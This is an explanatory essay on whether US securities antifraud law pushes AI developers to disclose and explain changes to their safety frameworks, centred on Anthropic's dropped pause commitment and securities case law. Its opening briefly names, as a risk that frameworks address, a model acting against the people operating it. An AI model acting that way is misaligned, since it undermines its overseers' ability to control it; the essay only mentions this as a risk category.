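# Securities antifraud law as pressure to explain changes in AI safety policies

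## The antifraud rule, AI safety frameworks and the argument that connects them

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, or acting against the people operating it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Developers write, interpret and revise these documents themselves, and in some revisions have dropped promises that outsiders took seriously.

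US securities law protects people who buy and sell investments. Its main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits lying to them about things that matter, along with some misleading silences, whether or not the investment trades on a stock exchange. AI developers raise very large sums from investors. If a developer publicly promises to stop work under certain conditions, takes investors' money, and later deletes the promise, the threat of a fraud claim might push it to admit the change and explain it. That is far from obvious, because the rule doesn't mention AI safety or giving reasons. Any pressure would have to come indirectly, from the developer's fear of having said something false or misleading.

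### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known case is Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) borrowed the idea of the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Each "AI Safety Level", or ASL, paired a band of model capabilities with the safeguards that models in that band would need. The company wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or to delay releasing them, if capabilities ran ahead of safeguards. When a test showed a model nearing the next level and the security measures for that level were not ready, staff would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training would not resume until the company had defined the next level and put its containment measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that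 it could afford a pause, a commitment that might matter to investors.

Anthropic also said in its September 2023 announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind, and it used nearly the same words in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the UK government.

Version 1.0 did contain a narrow exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and the company wrote in a footnote on measuring risk that other firms' dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

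Williams and Freund find a much broader exception in the second version, of October 2024. It remained in version 2.2, which was in force until February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under footnote 17, on page 13, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world. Anthropic's reasoning was that its addition to the total risk would then be small. In that case, it would also publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

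On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version, 3.0, has a table with one column for what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the demanding measures are now in the industry column, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the ASL-3 safeguards it already had in place as its own commitment.

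Some promises to delay survive in an appendix, and they turn on what competitors are doing:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
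- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" is a high bar, which version 3.0 defined as a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The appendix also contains no commitment to delay in the intermediate case, where several developers are close together at the frontier and one of them is careless. That is probably the situation most people had in mind when they asked what a pause promise was worth.

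In exchange, Anthropic added two kinds of publication. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and give the company's reasons for going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which the company expressly describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

### The reasons, and the argument about the old text

Anthropic's main reason, given in the policy's introduction, was that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the others set the pace of development and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

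In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. Second, Washington had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, the safeguards for higher levels looked very hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND called its own top security standard "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, was blunter in remarks to TIME, relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. He doubted that unilateral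 commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, placed the emphasis somewhat differently in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Writing in a personal capacity, Karnofsky said that the revision was primarily about fixing design flaws and did not stem from a sudden discovery that regulation was unlikely, which was fairly old news. One flaw was that declaring a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered enormously costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a motive not to declare it. This account overlaps a good deal with the official one and does not contradict it, but the two weight the reasons differently, and an outsider cannot easily tell which reason mattered most.

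Commentators also disagree about what Anthropic gave up. Much of the press treated the old text as a plain promise, as the headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* suggests. Karnofsky answers that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. But Karnofsky also accepts that readers could easily take the policy for a binding promise to pause even if rivals did not, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Williams and Freund similarly think footnote 17 made every commitment conditional in principle, and they had doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They also think the company let people believe the promise was binding and failed to correct them.

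Whether the document makes a unilateral promise seems to depend on the version. The case that it does is strong under the 2023 text, subject to the emergency exception and the company's power to amend. By 2025 the document had an unqualified commitment at the front and a serious qualification in a footnote near the back, so each side can quote it accurately. For a lawyer asking whether a company misled anyone, that mismatch matters more than who was right about the word "commit".

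Dropping a promise to pause also doesn't rule out pausing. According to its public version log, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April 2026, that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the February text's reasoning and its refusal to commit unilaterally. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and the deleted promise concerned whether Anthropic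 was required to.

OpenAI handled the same worry about rivals differently. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it kept safeguard requirements for itself but added a clause that lets it adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. So OpenAI reserved a power to relax its requirements later, whereas Anthropic removed its commitment before any rival's actions had forced it to. An investor who read OpenAI's clause had warning that the safeguards could loosen, but OpenAI would break a published promise if it loosened them under that clause without saying so.

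### What Rule 10b-5 prohibits

A security is an investment such as a share, a bond or a loan note that converts into shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that polices securities trading in the United States. It adopted Rule 10b-5 in 1942, using a power Congress had given it in section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

The rule has three parts. Part (a) prohibits using any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud". Part (b) prohibits making an untrue statement of a material fact, or leaving out a material fact when the omission makes the speaker's statements misleading. Part (c) prohibits any act, practice or course of business that operates as a fraud or deceit on anyone. All three apply only "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security".

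Limb (b) matters most for safety frameworks, since a framework consists of statements. It covers both falsehoods and half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a fact needed to understand them correctly. Suppose a developer tells investors that its framework requires a pause at a certain threshold, but does not mention that its board voted last week to remove the requirement. The statement might be true that day, but it would still mislead investors.

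A fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to see it as significantly altering the total mix of information. The rule can cover statements outside financial documents. Since the *Texas Gulf Sulphur* decision of 1968, which concerned a mining company's press release, courts have commonly asked whether the speaker made the statement in a manner reasonably calculated to influence investors. A policy that a company publishes on its website for anyone to read could meet that test.

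Both the SEC and private investors can enforce the rule. Its text gives investors no right to sue, but courts inferred one, which the Supreme Court later limited to people who had bought or sold the security. Private investors must also prove more than the SEC does.

| Element | What it means | Private investor must prove it | SEC must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material misstatement or misleading omission | The defendant said something false, or told a half-truth, about a material fact | Yes | Yes |
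| Scienter | The defendant intended to deceive or, in most courts, was highly reckless | Yes | Yes |
| Connection with a purchase or sale | The deception bears on a transaction in securities | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance | The investor bought or sold because of the deception | Yes | No |
| Economic loss | The investor lost money | Yes | No |
| Loss causation | The misstatement caused that loss | Yes | No |

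The last three rows matter for AI companies. An investor whose stake has multiplied in value has no loss to sue over, however misleading the safety policy was, but the SEC could still bring a case. Reliance can also be hard to prove. After the February revision, commenters on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued over whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had ever put any trust in the policy. An investor who had been equally sceptical and bought anyway could hardly claim to have relied on the promise to pause.

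### What it would mean to explain a change

An explanation duty is a legal obligation to give reasons for a change, rather than only to disclose it. People who want developers to "explain themselves" often conflate several demands, and a legal argument that secures one of them may not help with the others.

The least demanding of these is disclosure, which means telling people that the promise has gone. A developer can do even this well or badly. Anthropic has committed to publishing each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and to recording the differences in a change log. The entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one describing the document as a comprehensive rewrite and the other referring readers to the announcement. The company's website has marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for every version from 3.1 to 3.4, but none for 3.0. Karnofsky's post, as quoted by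 Williams and Freund, called the move away from implied pause commitments the biggest change, but the word "pause" does not appear in the announcement. The policy's introduction is quite open about the shift and even discusses a lone developer pausing, so Anthropic was not hiding anything. Still, a busy investor could have read the announcement and missed the shift.

A developer might also have to give reasons for a change. Anthropic did so at some length, and a California statute now requires large developers to publish a justification for material changes to their frameworks. But if a rule requires only that a company give reasons, any that sound respectable will do. A stricter rule would require the true reasons, meaning the considerations that actually moved the people who made the decision. A company would break that rule if it blamed its rivals when its board papers showed that the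 worry was next year's revenue. Outsiders need access to internal documents to check this, and a lawsuit or an SEC investigation is one of the few ways to get it.

Answering objections is the most demanding of all. A company can state its true reasons in full without engaging with the best case against them. Williams and Freund ended up fairly sympathetic to the February revision but still raised several objections. They argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. They also argued that it could have kept more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Karnofsky did answer a long list of such questions, but he wrote as an individual and noted that the views were not Anthropic's.

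### The argument in five premises

The argument is that Rule 10b-5 gives AI developers an incentive to explain changes in their safety policies, even if its text does not require them to. On this view, a developer that has softened a promise will find it safer to be candid about the change, although no regulator has ordered it to be. The argument has five premises, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow.

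1. *Statements in a safety framework can be false.* Some of them describe the present, such as a claim that certain security controls are in place, and those are true or false in the ordinary way. Promises are harder, because a promise that its maker later breaks or withdraws was not necessarily a lie. The argument needs at least some promises to carry a factual claim about the company's intentions, so that a developer that pledges to pause while its leaders have no intention of pausing has misstated a fact about itself.

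2. *These statements are material.* The audience that counts is investors, and they may care about quite different things from safety researchers. Anthropic's old policy supplies a decent argument that they should care. Karnofsky reported that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of models crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky also saw no plausible way to build the expected protections in that time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. A policy that might halt a company's main product for years looks like something a shareholder would want to know about, and so does its removal.

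3. *A change that the developer conceals or misdescribes misleads investors.* Old promises stay in circulation. They sit in news reports, pitch documents and people's memories, and investors may go on believing them after the company has stopped. A developer can also announce the change but give a false reason for it. For the argument to work, the law has to treat at least some of these situations as deception by the developer, and not as investors failing to keep up.

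4. *The developer faces a real prospect of liability.* There must be a sale of securities that the deception touches, someone entitled to bring a case, and evidence of scienter. A privately held company sells securities too, typically to selected investors without public registration, and Anthropic's share offering brings further rules into play. What matters here is how likely a claim is and how much it could cost, since a remote or trivial risk would change nobody's behaviour.

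5. *That prospect makes explaining cheaper than not explaining.* Explaining has costs of its own. It embarrasses the company and hands critics a text to pick apart, and every new sentence is one more statement that could turn out to be false. Against this the developer sets the chance that a claim over silence or a cover story would succeed, multiplied by what losing would cost. The argument requires the second sum to be larger. It also requires candour to beat the other ways of lowering the risk, such as announcing the change in a single bland sentence, or writing a framework that promises very little in the first place.

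## When silence about a changed policy is unlawful

The easiest way to handle a dropped promise is to say nothing about it, and Rule 10b-5 often allows that. The rule prohibits fraud, and a company can withhold information that investors would badly want without defrauding anyone. *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, illustrates this. On 17 March 1999 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Abbott a letter threatening severe consequences over quality control in its diagnostics division. Abbott did not issue a press release about the dispute until the end of September. In November it agreed to pay a $100 million fine and withdraw 125 products, and the court roughly estimated that the episode cost shareholders more than $5 billion.

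People who had bought Abbott shares in the meantime sued, and they lost because they could not find a false or misleading statement. They relied mainly on an annual report that Abbott had filed on 9 March, but Judge Easterbrook observed that the report could not have described an FDA letter dated eight days later. US law requires companies to report at set intervals and when they issue securities, and the court refused to use an antifraud rule to turn that into a duty to report continuously.

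### Macquarie and the half-truth

In 2024 the Supreme Court considered a harder case, in which the company allegedly had a separate legal duty to speak. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored liquids in tanks, including No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5%, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

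An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5, citing Item 303, an SEC regulation that requires companies to describe known trends likely to have a material effect on their revenue. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that breaching Item 303 could by itself support the claim. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024).

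The Court based its reasoning on the words "statements made" in limb (b) of the rule, which prohibits leaving out facts needed to keep those statements from being misleading. An investor therefore has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Limb (b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, where the speaker's silence on a subject doesn't make anything they have said misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

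Moab objected that companies could now hide what the SEC orders them to disclose. The Court answered that investors can still sue when the missing information makes a company's statement a half-truth, and that the SEC can enforce its own reporting rules. It also noted that Congress knew how to penalise pure omissions, since it had done so for registration statements, which companies file before a public offering.

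The same logic seems to apply to AI statutes. A developer that failed to justify material changes to its framework, as California requires, would break state law, but that alone would not violate limb (b). An investor would still need to identify a statement that the silence had made misleading.

In a footnote in *Macquarie*, the Court declined to decide what counts as a "statement made" or when a statement is misleading as a half-truth. It also left open whether limbs (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, can reach pure omissions. Those limbs don't mention statements, so an investor could try to argue that quietly removing a promise from a website is a deceptive practice. That argument faces a serious obstacle, because the underlying statute still requires deception, and the Court repeated its older rule that silence without a duty to disclose is not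 misleading under Rule 10b-5.

### False from the start, or overtaken by events

A developer may publish a promise sincerely and later change its mind. Courts consider two duties, which are easy to confuse, when deciding whether the old statement has become a half-truth.

Courts broadly accept that a company has a duty to correct a statement it believed when it made it but later learns was false from the start. The company must do so within a reasonable time. Courts disagree about whether there is also a duty to update, which would apply when a statement was true at first but later events made it misleading. Under *Gallagher*, a company that reports $500 million in profit when it earned $400 million must fix the error, but a company that forecasts $125 million for the next quarter and then earns $100 million has nothing to correct.

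The duty to correct would apply if a safety framework said the company had tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, and engineers later found that the test software had not been working. A sincere promise to pause that the board abandons two years later falls under the disputed duty to update. Most dropped promises are probably of this second kind, so the dispute matters a good deal. The securities lawyer Rosenblum called the law on both duties "still murky", and Mendelsohn and Brush, in *The Duties to Correct and Update*, describe it as a web of conflicting cases.

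The Seventh Circuit's position is the most favourable to developers. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company, Inc.* (1995), investors complained that an engine maker had issued optimistic press releases and then kept quiet about rising warranty costs. The court refused to recognise a duty to update. Rule 10b-5 requires courts to judge a statement in light of the circumstances in which the speaker made it, and the court took this to exclude liability for later events. A forecast can be fraudulent only if the company made it in bad faith or without a reasonable basis.

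In *Backman v. Polaroid Corporation* (1990), the First Circuit accepted that in "special circumstances" a statement might have a forward-looking meaning on which people could reasonably rely, and that a later change might then call for further disclosure. The court worried about how long such a duty would last, and did not have to apply it. Polaroid had launched an instant movie camera that sold badly. Its quarterly report in November 1978 mentioned "substantial expenses" from the product. Around the same time, the company cut its order by 110,000 units and then halted production. Its shares fell by about 20% after it disclosed more in February. A jury found for the investors, but the full appeals court overturned the verdict because the statement about expenses had been accurate and remained so. A promise to pause is far closer to the kind of forward-looking statement the court described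 than a remark about expenses is.

In New York, whether silence is unlawful depends on how definite the company's earlier statements were. The Second Circuit's *In re Time Warner Inc. Securities Litigation* (1993) concerned a media group with more than $10 billion of debt, which had heavily publicized its search for "strategic partners" to bring in money. The talks went poorly, and the company turned to a share offering that would dilute existing shareholders. Its share price fell from $117 to $94 within a week. The court agreed that a duty to update opinions and projections may arise, but found that Time Warner had expressed only hopes, without setting a date or calling a deal likely.

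The investors did better with a different argument. The court held that a company that announces a goal and how it plans to reach it may have to disclose alternatives "under active and serious consideration". It decided only that the case could continue, not that Time Warner had committed fraud. Still, the holding could matter to a developer that publicly presents pausing as its answer to catastrophic risk while its executives are well into drafting a policy without a pause.

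The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, has gone further. In 1993 Quaker Oats told investors that its guideline for the ratio of debt to total capital would be in the "upper-60 percent range". It repeated the guideline, and its annual report of September 1994 said the latest year-end ratio, 68.8%, was in line with it. By then Quaker was negotiating to buy the drinks company Snapple. It financed the purchase entirely with debt, which raised the ratio to about 80%, and its shares fell by roughly 10% after the deal was announced. In *Weiner v. Quaker Oats Company* (1997) the court held that a jury could find Quaker had a duty to update the guideline. None of the statements was false in isolation, but a reasonable investor could have expected Quaker to keep to the guideline or announce a significant change.

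A second claim in *Weiner* failed because of how the company worded its growth target, which matters to anyone drafting a framework. Quaker's chief executive had been "confident" of at least 7% earnings growth in the coming year. The annual report then committed the company to 7% growth "over time", and the court held that those two words cured any misleading effect.

The Eleventh Circuit's *Finnerty v. Stiefel Laboratories, Inc.* (2014) may be the most useful precedent for AI companies because it involved a privately held company. Stiefel, a family drug maker, announced in August 2007 that it "will continue to be privately held". In late 2008 the family began exploring a sale and hired advisers. Timothy Finnerty, a sales representative whom Stiefel had laid off, sold his shares back to the company in early 2009 for $16,469 each without knowing this. In April Stiefel agreed to a takeover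 by GlaxoSmithKline at about $68,515 a share. A jury awarded Finnerty $1.5 million, and the appeals court, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld the verdict.

The court reasoned that employees could reasonably take Stiefel's sentence as an assurance that the company was not for sale, because they had heard about the family's commitment to independence at nearly every company meeting. It conceded that an outsider might have found the sentence too vague to matter. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that has talked for years about its pause commitment to staff who hold its shares. But the court decided only that Stiefel had to update Finnerty before buying his shares, and left open when the company would have had to tell anyone else.

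*Macquarie* did not resolve this split. A claim for failure to update begins with something the company said, so it isn't a pure omission in the obvious sense. The Court wrote that limb (b) requires disclosing the information needed to make "statements already made" clear and complete, which helps investors a little. But the Court also read the rule's wording closely, which fits the Seventh Circuit's approach at least as well. Courts also still use the older case law. In February 2026, in *Ohio Carpenters Pension Fund v. Norfolk Southern Corp.*, the Second Circuit again quoted its remark from *Time Warner* that a company need not disclose a fact just because a reasonable investor would very much like to know it.

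Several of the best-known AI developers are in California, which adds to the uncertainty. An appeals court's rulings bind only the federal trial courts in its own territory, and California is in the Ninth Circuit. Judges there can draw on any of these five decisions but don't have to follow them.

### Five developers that drop a promise

Five hypothetical developers have each published a framework promising to pause training if a model crosses a stated danger threshold before its safeguards are ready. Each was sincere at the time but has now decided to drop the promise, and is selling shares to investors who remember the old text. We assume for now that those investors would care about the change and that each company's leaders know this.

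A developer that openly replaces its framework, with a dated announcement that it has dropped the pause commitment, faces little risk from investors who buy afterwards, because the new statement displaces the old one. Anthropic's February rewrite was broadly of this kind, although the announcement was less direct about pausing than the policy itself. Clear wording helps. In *Finnerty*, Stiefel argued that it had warned employees by telling them that management "continues to evaluate all options", and the court left the meaning of that phrase to the jury. The developer's main risk arises in the weeks before the announcement. If it sells shares after deciding to drop the promise but before telling anyone, it is in much the same position as Quaker in September 1994.

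Another developer might remove a promise from its policy page without announcing the change. The new page would not mislead someone who reads nothing else, but an investor who read the old page last year would have to rely on the duty to update. The developer would reply that it disclosed the change publicly by editing the page where the promise had appeared. That defense could succeed, but Quaker's was stronger because its corrective disclosure was in an annual report filed with the SEC, whereas few investors reread a web page to look for missing sentences.

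A company that quietly deletes a promise from its policy is in a much worse legal position if it publishes a change log that lists corrected typos but omits the deletion. That log is a half-truth, and an investor could sue over it even if the company had no duty to update its earlier statements. Judge Bownes, dissenting in *Backman*, also treated secrecy as evidence. He pointed out that Polaroid had asked its supplier to keep the production cut quiet, which suggested that Polaroid's report had not really told investors about the problem. An instruction to staff not to mention a policy edit would similarly suggest that the company had not really disclosed it.

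Suppose instead that the company leaves the old text up but stops following it. A model crosses the threshold, the safeguards aren't ready, and training continues. This developer is more exposed than the one that edited the page, because new investors can still find the promise and believe it, and no newer text corrects it. The Supreme Court has left open questions like whether the company makes a statement every day the page stays online or only once, on the day of publication. Under *Weiner* or *Finnerty*, an investor could argue that the promise was still alive and needed updating, while a court following *Stransky* would look for a new statement by the company. Sending investors a link to the page would probably count as one. Repeating a present-tense sentence such as "we test every model before release" after the testing had stopped might also count.

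Among developers that conceal the change, the one that simply stops mentioning the subject is best protected. It takes the framework down, cuts the slide from its investor presentation and makes no further claims about pausing. This is close to a pure omission, and under *Gallagher* the developer has nothing to correct. An old statement may still create liability in some courts, since Stiefel's announcement was about seventeen months old when Finnerty gave up his shares. A company that sells itself on safety will also find it hard to stay silent. *Backman* allows a company to reveal one fact about a product without revealing every other interesting one, but describing the remaining safeguards in detail to investors who think the commitment to pause still stands starts to look like a half-truth.

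Finally, a developer may repeat the old promise to investors after deciding to drop it. This exposes it to liability in every circuit, including the Seventh, because it is misstating its present intentions, and the claim does not depend on a duty to update. The investor must still have relied on the statement. Shortly before Stiefel announced its takeover, a member of the family told employees that there were no plans to change 160 years of family ownership. The court thought this might have been an outright misrepresentation, but Finnerty had not been at the meeting and so had not relied on it.

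The date of the decision could be hard to establish, because companies rarely abandon a policy in a single moment. In *Finnerty*, the court treated hiring an investment bank, after executives had met a possible buyer, as evidence that the sale had become serious. A draft replacement policy circulating among executives might be similar evidence that a policy change had become serious.

### The fact of the change and the reasons for it

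Quaker had a respectable reason for its silence, because announcing a higher debt guideline might have revealed its talks to acquire Snapple. The Third Circuit replied that Quaker could have announced the new guideline without mentioning an acquisition. The Eleventh Circuit held that Stiefel did not have to reveal its negotiations with a buyer and "could have merely said that a sale of the company was under consideration". Both courts found grounds for a duty to speak, but limited it to the fact that had made the old statement misleading.

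For a developer dropping its promise, the equivalent is one sentence, "We no longer commit to pausing." It would have to add its reasons only if omitting them made its account misleading. If it calls the deletion a routine update when a model has just crossed the threshold and a pause would have delayed its launch, that description is a half-truth, and the developer would have to give the missing reason to correct it. An invented reason would be an outright false statement rather than a half-truth. If the developer announced only that the promise no longer applied, a court following *Weiner* or *Finnerty* would probably find that it had said enough, so giving no reason can be safer than giving a partial one.

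## When a promise, or the reason for dropping it, is false

A developer that discusses its safety policy can still say something false. How a court checks whether a statement is false depends on the kind of statement, and a typical framework contains four kinds.

| Kind of sentence | Example | When it is false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | "We test every model before release" | The company does not test every model |
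| Promise | "We will pause training if safeguards fall behind" | When it made the promise, the company did not mean to pause or knew that it could not |
| Opinion | "We believe our safeguards keep catastrophic risk low" | The belief is both insincere and wrong, the sentence contains an untrue fact, or the company lacks the basis that a reader would assume |
| Aspiration | "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Almost never, because nobody can check it |

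A company that says it is "committed" to testing its models may be describing what its staff already do, promising what they will do, or just expressing a good attitude. A court would have to decide which from the surrounding text, and the more detail the company gives, the more likely a court is to treat its words as a claim of fact.

### Codes of conduct and puffery

Courts usually dismiss claims over aspirations as puffery, which is language too vague or promotional for a reasonable investor to rely on. Corporate codes of conduct are the standard example. Between April 2014 and December 2015, the Medicare regulator sent the health insurer Cigna more than 75 notices about compliance failures, and in January 2016 it suspended enrolment in Cigna's Medicare plans. During that period Cigna published a code of ethics in which executives wrote of their responsibility to act with integrity. It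 also told investors in an annual report that it had "established policies and procedures" for complying with the rules.

Cigna's shareholders sued under Rule 10b-5 and lost. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, Judge Cabranes (2019) called the company's code of ethics "a textbook example of 'puffery'". He complained that investors were following a formula of quoting a company's bland praise of compliance, pointing to a violation and alleging fraud. The court also found Cigna's annual report too generic to mislead anyone. It contrasted the report with the prospectus of JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar manufacturer, which had described the company's pollution-control equipment, 24-hour monitoring teams and record free of penalties. Investors in that earlier case could sue because the description was so specific. Cigna had also surrounded its statements with warnings that the rules were complicated and could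 change, which suggested caution more than confidence.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took a similar view in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). Hewlett-Packard had promoted its standards of business conduct after an earlier ethics scandal. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the company concluded that he had violated them. The court held that the standards were inherently aspirational, because they set out how people at the company ought to behave without implying that everyone did. The court also doubted that investors would base decisions on a document that SEC rules lead companies to publish anyway. An AI developer could now make the same argument about its safety framework, since California requires large developers to publish one, but the argument would not help much if the framework made specific claims that were untrue.

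A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings*, however, describes a later ruling that *Singh* had not made every code of conduct immaterial. Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen found that some courts after *Singh* had even allowed claims over boilerplate aspirations, and that the jeweller Signet had settled a case for $240 million. Investors had also accused Signet of hiding problems in its lending business, so the settlement is a poor guide to the cost of a misleading code.

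Polek (2026) points out in *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* that a vague label can become a factual claim once a company attaches specifics to it. Calling a company "AI-driven" is probably puffery, but stating how many customers use its AI is not. The opening pages of a safety framework often resemble Cigna's code, while the sections on thresholds, tests and security controls are closer to JinkoSolar's prospectus.

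### A security page written for customers

SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software, had a "Security Statement" on its website to reassure customers. According to the statement, the company followed a recognised cybersecurity framework, developed its software securely, monitored its network, enforced a password policy and strictly limited employees' access to its systems. In December 2020 SolarWinds disclosed that attackers had inserted a vulnerability into its main product, Orion, which government agencies and private companies used across the United States. The US government later blamed Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud.

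In July 2024 Judge Engelmayer, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claims over the Security Statement to continue. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024) explains that his analysis concentrated on access and passwords. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had given staff administrator access almost indiscriminately and that people inside the company had long recognised the problem. A security researcher had allegedly warned the company that the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", was publicly available. Brown allegedly knew from internal assessments that the published statement was untrue.

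SolarWinds argued that it had written its Security Statement for customers, not investors. The judge replied that it was "well established that false statements on public websites can sustain securities fraud liability". A developer therefore cannot escape Rule 10b-5 just by putting its framework on a safety page addressed to researchers and policymakers. Publishing the framework voluntarily does not protect the developer either. The surviving claim against SolarWinds rested on the allegation that the company had described controls it did not have. Downes and colleagues note that no law required it to publish the statement, and that the claim did not depend on any duty to reveal what Brown knew.

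But the judge dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts that praised the company's security, because they did not describe its practices in enough detail for a reasonable investor to rely on them. He also dismissed the claims over SolarWinds' first reports of the attack. The company had filed one of these only two days after learning of the attack, and he refused to judge it by what investigators learned later. A developer that honestly underestimated a model's abilities in an early test report could make the same defense.

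The ruling decided only that the SEC's allegations, if true, could amount to fraud, and no court ever decided whether they were true. In July 2025 the two sides said they had agreed to settle, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025). In November the SEC dropped the case. Its *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) ended the case with prejudice, so the agency cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's public notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributed the decision to the agency's discretion and said it did not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* suggests that the agency may be less willing to bring fraud claims over cybersecurity statements.

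The dismissal did not overturn the 2024 ruling. Both the SEC and private investors can still cite it, and other courts may follow its reasoning, although they do not have to. But a developer has less reason than in 2024 to fear that the SEC would sue over an inaccurate safety page.

### Checkable claims about AI

Judges have been similarly demanding about claims concerning AI products. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) covers nine rulings in investor suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025. In all nine, the court dismissed at least part of the case. Some claims about checkable facts survived. The e-commerce company GigaCloud had told investors it used "complex AI software", but employees said it relied on manual computations and needed 100 IT staff to maintain them. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, had said its cars operated with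 "the human out of the loop", and the defendants did not dispute that humans helped operate them.

Comparisons are harder to challenge. Cruise had also called its cars "safer than a human driver". The investors alleged that the cars drove erratically but did not say whether human drivers do the same, and the court dismissed the claim. An investor would face the same difficulty with a developer that called its safeguards the strongest in the industry.

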